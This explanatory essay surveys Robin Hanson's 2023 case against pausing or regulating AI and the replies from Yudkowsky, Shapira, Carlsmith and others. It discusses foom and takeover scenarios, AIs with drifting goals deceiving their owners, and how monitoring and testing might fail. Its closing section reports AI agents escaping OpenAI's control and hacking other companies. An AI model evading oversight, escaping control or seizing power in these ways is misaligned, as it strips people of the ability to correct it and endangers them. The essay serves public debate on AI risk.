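# Robin Hanson's 2023 arguments against pausing and regulating AI, and the replies

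## What was the 2023 dispute over pausing AI, and what part did Hanson play in it?

In the spring of 2023, thousands of researchers, executives and members of the public asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued that the laboratories should continue. He had been arguing publicly about the dangers of AI since 2008, most often with the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2023 he made his case in blog posts, a magazine essay and more than a dozen interviews and debates.

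Developers build an AI model by training it, which means running enormous amounts of data through large clusters of computer chips. A pause halts the training of systems above a set level of capability or computing power, whether developers agree to it or governments enforce it. People can keep using existing systems.

### The pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay

The request came in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", the language model that OpenAI had released the same month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

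During the six-month pause, the signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors to check that developers kept to them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, policymakers would set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, fund safety research and make developers liable for the harm their systems caused. The Future of Life Institute denied that it wanted to ban all AI research or withdraw products already on the market in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March.

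A footnote to the letter lists technologies that society had already held back, including human cloning and changes to the human germline (the genes that parents pass on to children). The institute offered these as proof that a pause could work. Hanson draws the opposite lesson from similar examples, because he counts human genetic engineering among the promising technologies that fear has blocked.

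The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and the institute counts its six months from that day, but it became public about a week later. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported it for Fortune early on 29 March. Accounts differ over whether it came out on the 28th or the 29th, probably because of time zones. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, shared the text online with a time stamp of 04:04 on 29 March. If that was universal time, it was 9:04 p.m. on the 28th in California and 12:04 a.m. on the 29th in New York.

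Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatures on the first day, and the Future of Life Institute had 27,565 by 5 May. When the six months ran out in September, the institute put the total above 30,000 in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). Its website now shows 31,810. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field.

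No laboratory paused. By early May, however, the White House had summoned the heads of the leading AI companies to discuss regulation, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was taking first steps toward a law, according to Reason's *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?*. In polling that Hanson quoted in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a May blog post, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause in "some kinds of AI development".

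Many people besides Hanson criticized the letter. Within days, four AI experts whose work it cited had voiced concern about it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. One prominent figure objected that the signatories were asking for much too little.

Yudkowsky (2023) explained why he had not signed the letter in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for Time magazine dated 29 March. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger. More than sixty years had passed between the first work on AI and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could well take at least half that long, or thirty years. He argued that if the first attempt failed, nobody would be left to make a second.

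Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

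That last demand divided people who shared his worry. Readers discussed the essay on the EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often rank AI among the gravest dangers. One reader who feared advanced AI still thought that bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal. Another recalled that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war, though neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons.

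Hanson faced two proposals, a six-month halt and a permanent one. He came to treat them as nearly the same, and explained why in an April 2023 interview.

### Hanson, ems and the foom debate

Hanson worked on AI before he became an economist. Reason's *Robin Hanson* lists him as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, and his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He is best known for his work on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, forecasts a society that runs on brain emulations.

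Hanson uses "em" to mean a working copy of a human brain that runs on a computer. Its owner could copy it, speed it up or improve it like other software, yet it would remember a human life and think in a human way. Hanson expects that ems may stay cheaper than other kinds of AI for many important tasks, and he regards them as far more human. He has spent years picturing a future in which machine minds do most of the work and biological humans have retired to the edge of the economy. That picture shapes his writing about AI, and most of his opponents do not share it as a starting point.

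Yudkowsky, Hanson's most important opponent, once blogged with him. The Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* describes the blog of that name, now Hanson's own, as a group project before 2009, for which he and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. In 2008 the two argued there at length about what they called foom, and the exchange later came out as an e-book.

Foom is a scenario in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it soon becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. A developer sets the system to work on improving itself, and it finds an unusually powerful method that no competitor has. Each gain makes it better at finding the next. It begins as a tiny part of the world economy and overtakes everyone else before its owners notice anything wrong or can act.

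Whether that would be a disaster depends on alignment, which is how closely an AI system's behaviour and goals match what its makers or users want. If a poorly aligned system is one among thousands, it can do only limited harm, and its owners can correct it or switch it off. After a foom, nobody would be strong enough to do either. Yudkowsky thought such an outcome was likely. Hanson expected many organisations to have many AIs, which would improve in small steps and be kept in check by law and by their rivals.

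He kept writing about the question for fifteen years, and had largely formed his case against a pause before anyone proposed one. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists seven of his pieces published between 2009 and 2022, the last titled "Why Not Wait?". In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that it is usually better to wait until a problem appears in substantial form before spending effort on it, and that people who save their resources have more to work with later.

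### What Hanson wrote and said in 2023

His main contributions that year, in order, were these:

- 3 March: "AI Risk, Again", a blog post in which he restated his position after the alarm over ChatGPT, more than three weeks before the pause letter came out.
- By mid-April: *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a short blog post on why people recoil from vivid pictures of the future.
- 14 April: *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* in Quillette, an essay for an online magazine in which he answered both the letter and Yudkowsky.
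- 15 April: Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), a podcast interview that went to subscribers first and to everyone else two days later.
- 11 May, most likely: a livestream debate with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, for the libertarian magazine Reason.
- 11 May: *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, his attempt to explain why the two sides disagree.
- 25 May: "To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI", in which Hanson, in *Overcoming Bias*, invited readers to picture a future that had managed to prevent powerful AI forever.
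- By 29 June: *Foom Liability*, a proposal to make AI owners pay heavily for accidents that resemble the early stages of a foom.

Two of these dates are uncertain. Hanson's list of his appearances, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, puts the Tallinn debate on Friday 12 May, but Reason holds its livestream on Thursdays, so the debate probably took place on 11 May. Hanson's *Foom Liability* is undated. The blogger Peter McCluskey replied to it on 29 June in his own *Foom Liability* (2023), and took it as partly a response to the calls for a pause. Hanson's blog does not list Hanson's piece among the posts between 29 April and 26 May, so June looks likely. However, he already mentions "foom liability" in his post of 11 May, so April is also possible.

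The Bankless interview is the clearest record of what Hanson thought of the letter itself. The hosts, who normally cover cryptocurrency, had earlier interviewed Yudkowsky, who "scared the daylights" out of them, according to *A strange and interesting podcast on AI, AI Doom, and the future* (2023), and they invited Hanson as a follow-up. In the Podchaser transcript, he told them that six months would teach researchers very little, and that the main use of a short pause was to give governments time to pass a law prolonging it. Asked to suppose that the whole world could enforce such a halt, he still preferred to let the technology advance.

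Tallinn, a technology investor who helped write the software behind Skype, took the other side in the livestream. According to the summary at the top of Reason's *Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson*, Tallinn supported pausing AI and Hanson opposed it.

That debate was one of a series that Hanson had largely arranged himself. He had heard a rumour that AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters in a forecasting study had discussed four global risks at length, and that discussion had brought the two groups closer on every risk except AI. This matched his own experience that the sides talk past each other, and he invited people who disagreed to record conversations with him. Those who accepted included the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Roman Yampolskiy, the AI-risk researcher Katja Grace and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

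He came away no more inclined to regulate. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* he called it "way too early" for strong action, but he accepted a few measures that he thought would impose little burden and be useful whoever turned out to be right. Besides liability for foom, they included insurance against a sudden loss of most jobs and a rule that developers train AI only inside secure operating systems.

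### The EA Forum debate of September 2023

Hanson did not take part in the best-organised debate over a pause. On 8 September Ben West announced a series of essays on the EA Forum, now collected on the forum's *AI Pause Debate* page. He modelled it loosely on Cato Unbound, an online magazine in which several writers take turns on a single question. He did not expect the participants to agree, but hoped to clarify the options and their likely effects.

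Eleven people had accepted, each speaking for themselves and not for an employer:

- David Manheim of the research group ALTER
- Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI
- Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts
- Holly Elmore, who campaigned for a pause
- Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research
- Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works
- Nora Belrose of EleutherAI
- Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy
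- Quintin Pope of Oregon State University
- a researcher at a major AI laboratory and a university professor, both anonymous

Three of them opened the series on 16 September. Manheim described what a pause would involve, Belrose set out its risks and Larsen offered concrete policies. After that, a different author was to post a new essay each day, while the participants commented on each other's work and other forum users could join in. The blogger Scott Alexander closed the series with a summary on 10 October. Many participants understood a pause as a government policy that stops training runs above some threshold of computing power. The letter's signatories had asked for a voluntary halt first and for government action only if that failed.

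Hanson was not among the eleven, and the forum lists none of his posts under the debate. He made his arguments separately. The debate post closest to them, at least in subject, is an essay by Barnett on the possibility that a pause would never end.

Hanson made three main arguments. First, he argued that most fear of AI is really fear that our descendants will differ greatly from us, which he said will happen with or without AI. Second, he argued that the catastrophe Yudkowsky described would take a long chain of unlikely events, and that people in 2023 knew too little about future AI systems to prepare for it. Third, he argued that a pause motivated by fear could stop progress permanently, as he believes happened with nuclear energy. He preferred to make the owners of AI systems pay for the harm those systems do.

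## Is fear of AI mostly fear of change?

Hanson set out the first of these arguments, about fear of strange descendants, in a short blog post in April 2023. He wrote that in four decades among futurists and their audiences, he had seen people feel vaguely hopeful about the future until someone described it in plausible detail, and then quickly become deeply uncomfortable. They usually reassure themselves that it is only science fiction. ChatGPT made that harder, because anyone could now talk to a machine and struggle to tell it from a person.

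### Unaligned descendants without AI

Hanson argued that the future was never going to match present values, even if nobody built AI. He relied on three assumptions:

- Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have documented in detail.
- Cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
- That pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

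Hanson concluded that our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour, and so be unaligned, in AI safety terms. If this happens fast enough, older generations will still be alive and in conflict with their more powerful descendants.

At fifty times today's rate, a decade would bring 500 years' worth of change. Hanson's own example, a thousand years of change in a decade, would require a hundred times today's rate.

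In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased several conversations about AI that Hanson recorded in 2023. Such numbers may come from the history of economic growth, which Hanson described in one of these conversations to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He said that the economy now doubles about every 15 years. A few hundred years ago it took 1,000 years to double, and 20,000 years ago it took 250,000. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold. Another fiftyfold increase would cut the doubling time to less than four months.

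Two earlier accelerations are weak evidence that another will come, and it is unclear whether one could happen without machine minds. In his Quillette essay, Hanson suggested that an economy dominated by AI might grow far faster than today's. The ems in his book are also machine minds. If growth on that scale depends on them, a world that stopped building AI would also slow its cultural change, and few people alive today would meet descendants they found alien. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson named other technologies that could change human values, including genetic engineering and mind-reading, but he did not estimate how fast they would do so.

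Other critics doubted that values had changed as much as Hanson believed. The researcher Katja Grace suggested that people's practical aims change a great deal while a core, such as wanting to experience happiness, stays much the same. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people rarely know which of their own goals are fundamental.

Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian, once over the shock, would see a lot of good in the modern world and on reflection endorse most of its values, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson said such a visitor might resent that people no longer worship the old gods or defer to their elders, and that they care more about romance than about family duty. Mowshowitz replied that many of the old customs had served a practical purpose, and that a Greek who learned that nobody now gained anything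 by worshipping Apollo might stop. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancients would be. This part of the dispute rests on judgement, because nobody can test how the ancients would react.

### How this future differs from foom

Hanson then compared his human future with a foom that ends in everyone's death. He saw three main differences.

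The descendants in foom are made of "metal and math", while those in the human future are made of flesh. Hanson asked whether that difference could really matter so much. Foom also happens much faster, which he considered implausible for reasons that concern how likely foom is. He granted that a single AI would be less likely than a whole world of successors to respect the property of obsolete humans. In the human future, older people might at least retire to the margins and live off their investments, but he thought even this was far from assured if a decade brought a thousand years of cultural change.

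Many of his readers thought this missed the main point, that everybody dies in foom. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". People who dislike a cultural change can argue against it, adapt to it or raise children who reverse it, but nobody would be left to do any of these things after extinction.

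Hanson answered by asking how sure his readers were that human descendants would behave better. In the Quillette essay, he pointed out that working adults could already try to kill all the retirees and take their property. He thinks affection and morality do less to stop them than the threat of punishment and the fear that whoever starts one such grab may become the target of the next.

Hanson's comparison with retirees favours his critics. Workers expect to grow old, and many of the retirees are their parents. Younger generations have also replaced older ones through enormous cultural changes without exterminating them, but there is no such record for machines that outclass people at everything. Carlsmith objects that Hanson takes too much for granted, because laws and social pressure may not keep protecting humans once AIs hold most of the hard power.

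### Would voters have blocked past changes?

Hanson also claimed that most people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. If those changes were good on balance, progress has depended partly on the public not foreseeing them. It is then dangerous for people to suddenly see further ahead, because voters may stop one change after another until progress ends. He gave nuclear energy and the genetic engineering of humans as examples.

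Mowshowitz partly agreed. He accepted that most people would at first recoil from the world of a billion years from now, and would rather have its wealth with values closer to their own. But he thought that people who could see a world with abundant nuclear power would recognise that blocking it had been a mistake. If so, a clearer view of the future might sometimes make voters more willing to accept change. Hanson's two examples cannot settle this, because he chose them from technologies the public resisted.

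Many people who fear AI have also spent their lives promoting other technologies. One reader told Hanson that he and his friends welcomed new technology in general but feared superhuman AI for specific reasons. James Hughes is a clear example. As a transhumanist, he wants people to use technology to exceed their biological limits. In 2010 the bioethicist Nick Agar attacked him by name for this, warning that radically enhanced humans would become a hostile ruling class. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), Hughes still defends gradual, democratic enhancement, but now thinks Agar's warning applies to "completely alien machine minds" and the oligarchs building them.

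A general dislike of change cannot explain a position like that. Hanson acknowledged in a 2026 blog post that people who warn of doom have usually welcomed some earlier big changes. He considers this normal among opponents of new technology, and still wants concrete reasons to expect that AI will turn out worse than past changes.

He has become more pessimistic about cultural change too. In the same post he wrote that too many big cultural changes are now making the world worse. But he thinks it unlikely that we can usefully slow change as a whole, and he sees little reason to block a few changes at random.

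### Othering

In the Quillette essay Hanson made a sharper accusation, that people were "othering" AIs, or marking them out as a group for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. Frightened people, he wrote, often unite against the source of their fear by calling it dangerously different. People who other a group refuse to trade, negotiate or exchange ideas with it as they would among themselves, because they expect a conflict or see a chance to dominate. Most people now say they disapprove of treating other humans or even animals this way, but Hanson thought othering AIs was becoming respectable. He blamed this partly on prejudice against metal minds and partly on fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like. People had learned over the last few centuries, he argued, that they usually gain more by trading with enemies than by trying to control or destroy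 them.

By May 2023, Hanson was using othering to explain the whole disagreement, and in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* he called it his "best one-factor model" of why opinions differ. He argued that people vary in how strongly they side with humans against AIs, just as they vary in how strongly they side with their own sex, race or nation. In his account, people evolved to favour the particular groups that helped them spread their descendants. They then generalised the habit, favouring their own side more strongly the stranger the other side feels, and to many people AI feels about as strange as anything can.

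Hanson's evidence was that people who side most with humans also tend to expect human values to change slowly and within limits, and early AIs to think less like people, drift further and be more deceitful. He thought these correlations would be puzzling unless partiality toward humans explained them, though he allowed that seeing differences can also cause othering.

A less puzzling explanation for the pattern is that fears of strange values, drift and deceit all follow from one technical belief, that developers have little control over what an AI ends up wanting. One of Hanson's readers made the related point that people worried about AI think possible AIs differ from one another far more than humans do, so a single line from "us" to "them" misdescribes their view. Hanson also based the pattern on conversations he had arranged with volunteers, fourteen by his own list, and gave no measurements.

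Even if Hanson is right about the motive, the fear could still be justified. A person who dislikes snakes by instinct may be correct that a particular snake is venomous. Hanson used the same principle to defend himself when he wrote that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of unusual ways of thinking, and added that this "doesn't obviously make me wrong".

In Carlsmith's reconstruction of Hanson's argument, people who worry about AI think that AIs are more likely than future humans to kill everyone, or to fill the future with things of no value. Hanson denies both claims and infers that the greater fear of AIs must be arbitrary favouritism. This diagnosis of prejudice therefore fails if AIs really are more dangerous.

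Carlsmith adds that some differences warrant fear. If a man who likes murder is about to gain power, his neighbours may reasonably try to control him. Carlsmith also rejects the charge that people like Yudkowsky look down on machines for being machines. In his experience, they care little whether a mind runs on silicon, and are generally happy to care about the welfare of an AI that can feel.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay defended another part of Hanson's case, arguing that clever people could in principle band together against everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and little sense of belonging to one group. AIs might be just as divided, the reader said, and if so, stories about "the AIs" acting together against "the humans" lump AIs together as prejudice does with people. Another reader replied that if none of the AIs is well aligned, divisions among them may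 not help humans.

Hanson has kept making the charge. He began *Don't Other AIs*, a post of 25 September 2026, by asking the chatbot Grok 4.6 to summarise how humans usually treat those they regard as other (Hanson, 2026).

### AIs as descendants

Hanson would rather people think of AIs as their descendants, or "mind children". He compares building them to settling other planets. In his view, people who stay on Earth would have no strong reason to resent relatives who leave and prosper, and no better reason to resent minds that spread into new ways of thinking.

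Hanson expects AIs to really resemble humans, because companies will build them to fill human jobs and suit human customers. In Lantz's paraphrase, he compared this to raising children, who are pressed to act as if they share their parents' values and eventually acquire them. He also warned against enslaving any AI that might resent it. Because AIs are easy to copy, he expects competition to keep their wages near the cost of running them. Owners would then lose little by freeing them, while a revolt could kill many people.

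Carlsmith thinks it is too quick to infer an AI's values from its training, because an AI could do a human job well without wanting what a human wants. Grace raised a different worry, that an AI might behave like a person and experience nothing at all. She would see a future full of such machines as having lost what matters. Hanson thought this problem would be cheap to solve, because customers would pay at least 5% more for some kinds of AI worker if they had experiences. Grace suspected that many customers would prefer workers without them. Hanson also argued that evolution favours creatures who favour their descendants. A reader objected that this holds only for genetic descendants, and AIs don't carry anyone's genes.

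Carlsmith has more trouble with Hanson's appeal to fairness. Hanson told Grace that our ancestors took the risk that we would abandon what they cared about, and asked why we should not let our descendants choose what to become. Carlsmith answers that we are glad the Greeks did not mould us because almost any being is glad of the process that gave it its values. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after reflection. If Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery is wrong, preserving it forever would have been a mistake by his own standards.

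Hanson cannot easily use that defence, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed. On his account, our descendants' values might horrify us even after we fully understood them. Carlsmith points out that, for anyone who cares how the future goes, this is a reason to steer human values more rather than to worry less about AI. But Carlsmith is uncomfortable with controlling future people, and he credits Hanson with noticing that controlling the values of AIs should prompt some of the same discomfort.

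Hanson was blunter in the 2026 post that discussed earlier opponents of change. He wrote that AIs are "our descendants, not co-existing rivals", and that people should show them the indulgence they usually show descendants, which includes expecting them to win conflicts with us. He argued that AIs inherit human culture, including some respect for ancestors, because developers train them on human writing. He granted that they might kill those ancestors but thought it "hardly something to expect".

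### What signatories said about their motives

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. Writing for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they contacted the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%. They spoke to 21 of the contributors in person, and the rest filled in written forms.

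Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". They shared a belief that AI was developing too fast, and many signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, unhealthy attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies.

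The signatories interviewed objected to particular harms, many already visible in 2023, and few seem to have been troubled by the thought of strange descendants. Many did complain about speed, which Hanson could cite as a sign that they feared change. The interviews are also evidence against assuming that everyone who signed the letter feared foom.

The replies cannot rule out a hidden motive, since people may not know why they recoil from something. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased. It consists of experts who chose to sign the pause letter and then to reply, so it provides almost no evidence about the wider public.

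Polls reach more people but reveal less about their reasons. In a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults that Hanson quoted, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When he polled his Twitter followers, most respondents named foom as their main fear about AI. Neither poll separates fear of a specific catastrophe from unease about the future in general. To do that, researchers would have to show the same people vivid futures without AI and check whether those who disliked them most were also the most afraid of AI.

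## Was the danger too unlikely and too distant to justify a pause?

The case for a pause is strongest if a foom is fairly likely and could come soon. Hanson disputed both points in his blog post of 3 March 2023, when many people on Twitter were calling the release of ChatGPT reckless. He expected AI to transform the economy eventually, but thought it was much too early to slow AI down.

### Growth, control and competition

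Hanson began with economic growth. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go through a roughly ten-year transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years, as it does now. He thought the most likely cause was AI, in the form of ems (computer emulations of human brains) or something stranger.

Hanson based the figure of a few months on factories. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he explained that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. But factories cannot make their own workers, and people take decades to grow up. If factories could also make machines as capable as people, the whole economy could double as fast as a factory pays for itself. If it doubled every three months, it would be sixteen times larger after a year.

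Hanson expected human control of AI to be imperfect. He compared the problem to the one owners have with managers, who take something for themselves because nobody can watch everything they do. Economists call what they take agency rents. Political and military leaders collect them too, and sometimes seize a whole country. Hanson argued that competition keeps these losses bearable, even though large organisations are already "super-intelligences" compared with any one person.

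He accepted that rents might rise when the agents are AIs, because biological humans would be slower, less competent and culturally more distant from them. But he thought humans would still be rich if rents rose to two to four times today's level. Suppose, as an invented example, that managers now keep 5% of what an enterprise produces. Quadrupling that share would cut the owners' share from 95% to 80%, and an economy that doubled every three months would make up the difference in about three weeks. An AI might occasionally take over an enterprise in something like a coup, but each enterprise would be a small part of the economy.

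Hanson gave no measurements to support his range of two to four. He noted that economists have not found agency problems to be worse with smarter agents, but they have studied human agents, whose abilities vary little compared with the gap his critics fear. Liron Shapira, who later started the podcast Doom Debates, made this objection in a reply that same month. He thought our success in managing groups of people shows very little about whether we could manage something far more intelligent than any of them.

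In Quillette, Hanson explained why he expected suppliers to keep AIs under control. Many organisations would sell competing AIs and test them in unusual situations, especially for deception. Testing is cheap, and makers are liable for damage and embarrassed by failures. When an AI misbehaved, its makers and their customers would usually suffer most of the harm, so both would have good reason to look for problems.

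### Would AIs respect human property?

Hanson also thought that AIs with strange goals might leave humans alone. He extended his argument about why workers do not rob retirees to AIs, which would need laws to keep the peace among themselves. If some AIs seized human property, the others would have to wonder whether they would be next. He wrote that even today's most powerful organisations usually look for broad support before they act.

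A foom would remove that protection. In the Bankless interview, Hanson said the main danger in Yudkowsky's scenario was that the AI would have no equals to offend, and that its changed goals mattered less. He considered a war between humans and robots far more likely than a takeover by a single AI. But he added that people also divide by age, sex, profession and nation, and that any of these divisions might matter more than the one between humans and machines. He also did not promise that humans would keep their place, and noted that cars had displaced horses.

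Shapira doubted that laws would protect humans from a vastly stronger group. In a 2024 debate with Hanson, he compared humanity's position to that of a Jew in Poland in 1940, whom no legal system would save. One listener wondered why Hanson expected billions of AIs to fail to cooperate when tens of millions of people manage to form a state. Deterrence works only if rivals are roughly equal in strength and stay divided, and even then they must have some reason to include humans in the peace.

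### What a foom would require

Hanson thought a foom was possible but would take an unusual combination of events. Drawn together from his March post and the Bankless interview, the main conditions are:

- An AI finds a way to improve itself that is far better than any earlier method.
- The method works across a very wide range of tasks.
- It keeps working through many orders of magnitude of improvement, perhaps ten.
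- Competitors do not get hold of it in time.
- The AI manages its own enormous growth without internal conflict.
- It becomes an agent with its own plans, where most AI systems are tools.
- Its goals end up radically different from those its owners wanted.
- The owners fail to notice, or fail to stop it, until it can hide or defend itself.

In April 2023 Hanson put the chance of all this at "much less than one percent". He argued that most innovation comes in small steps. He had told AI Impacts in 2019 that even the biggest jumps in locomotive performance were a small part of the total improvement, and that a few famous papers receive only a modest share of all academic citations. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a real jump, but thought it no bigger than others in seventy years of computing.

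Humans, farming and industry each brought a larger jump, and Hanson conceded that each jump may have come from a single underlying innovation. But in each case a large part of the relevant world grew together. He knew of no case where one tiny part had suddenly exterminated all the rest.

Shapira questioned whether history is a guide to this danger. He asked readers to imagine a 100-megaton bomb falling on New York. They would work out the explosion's effects to find out whether it would kill everyone on Earth, and nobody would ask whether such a sudden collapse fit past economic growth. Hanson replied that his critics offered no other way to estimate the rates, and that it was hard to take seriously a scenario that combined many unlikely assumptions merely because they were possible.

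They also disagreed about what intelligence is. Shapira believes that one mind can become far better than humans at reaching almost any goal. Hanson thinks that humans outdid other apes mainly by copying one another, which let useful discoveries spread and accumulate. He doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could suddenly raise. Shapira pointed to AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess from the rules without copying human games. Chess is a narrow test, however. Hanson had said of AlphaGo that experienced researchers could list the simplifications that made Go easier than most real tasks.

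### Why the conditions cannot simply be multiplied

A long list of conditions can make an outcome look very unlikely. If each of the eight conditions had an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. The 50% figure is an illustration, and Hanson did not assign a probability to each condition.

The answer changes greatly if the conditions tend to hold together. Suppose there is an even chance that a single machine can raise its intelligence quickly. If it can, each condition has a 90% chance of holding, and if it can't, each has a 10% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all eight hold is about 22% (half of 0.9 to the eighth power), more than fifty times the earlier result.

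In 2024, Shapira put the chance of doom at about 50%, while Hanson put it below 1%. Shapira counted seven conditions in Hanson's case and objected that multiplying their probabilities was a known trick. He argued that someone who already accepts that an AI has improved enormously and has the wrong goals should also expect that monitoring has probably failed.

Hanson had answered part of this in 2023. He wrote that the AI is vastly superior only after the foom, so that superiority cannot explain why its owners missed the early stages. This is a good point about deception, but it does not make the conditions independent. Hanson told Bankless that speed was the most likely reason owners would notice nothing, so a large enough breakthrough would make monitoring more likely to fail.

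Some of his readers thought the list was too long. An AI's goals need not change during a foom if they were wrong from the start, and some routes to disaster involve no foom. An estimate of the danger from foom alone therefore understates the total danger, by an amount that depends on the other routes.

### The case for waiting

Hanson argued that even people who expected trouble could do little about it in 2023, because engineers learn to control a technology mostly by using real examples of it. Nobody in 1500 could have done much to prepare for the weapons or organisations of the twentieth century. In the AI Impacts conversation, he had imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war and social media addiction. He thought any resources not saved for later would be better used to improve control of existing organisations. On this view, a pause would teach researchers little,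 because it would delay the systems they needed to learn from.

Hanson accepted that early work would make sense if AI were to arrive all at once, with no warning. If the average wait were two centuries, the chance of its arriving in any given year would be about 0.5%, high enough to justify preparing now. He rejected this reasoning because he expected progress in many small steps, with visible problems along the way. He also worried that if people raised the alarm too early, the public would learn to ignore it.

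Shapira agreed that people in 2023 knew too little to control advanced AI, but thought the comparison with 1500 failed in other respects. The most obvious difference is that nobody in 1500 was building a twentieth-century weapon, while in 2023 several companies were trying to build AI that matched or exceeded people.

In the 2024 debate, Hanson expected data on AI replacing human workers to give warning in time. Shapira compared this to tigers watching the Industrial Revolution. By the time they could see from economic figures what humans were becoming, they could not have evolved nearly fast enough to save themselves. Humans can react much faster than evolution, so the comparison is exaggerated. But employment data may still give a late warning, because companies can take years to reorganise work around a machine that can already do it.

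Jaan Tallinn argued for a pause against Hanson in Reason's livestream. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said that people at competing laboratories talked sensibly about the need to coordinate and be careful, but never said when. Hanson also left the timing unclear, because he proposed waiting for serious problems without saying how serious they had to be.

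### How long did Hanson think there was?

Waiting to act is less risky if the danger is a century away. Hanson estimated that human-level AI would arrive around 2150, at a time when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news. He was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it.

Hanson had once overestimated AI progress. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about impressive new AI programs, concluded that human-level machines must be close and left for Silicon Valley. He came to believe that such demonstrations appear every decade and reveal little about how much work remains. He preferred to judge progress by earnings. Far more of the world's income went to human workers than to machines, and AI's share was tiny and had been rising very slowly.

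Other forecasters now expect much less time. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave human-level AI, under a four-part definition, a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, as of February 2026. Their median forecast had once been fifty years away. But Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who has long warned about AI, told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that human-level AI could easily take more than a decade, and that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

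In 2026 a reader suggested that Hanson had changed his mind about dates and asked him to explain. He replied only that he had "said nothing about timescales" in his post. His last clear estimate is still 2150, which he gave before the AI systems that led other forecasters to predict earlier dates. A person can reject foom and still think the comparison with 1500 no longer holds.

### Testing and monitoring in 2026

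Hanson wrote in March 2023 that people should work harder on controls once they could see "concrete serious control problems". Such problems have now appeared. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 AI agents at OpenAI began to escape the company's control and reached the internet, and that by July they were hacking other companies. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and the public learned only in August that the first announcements had made things sound much better than they were.

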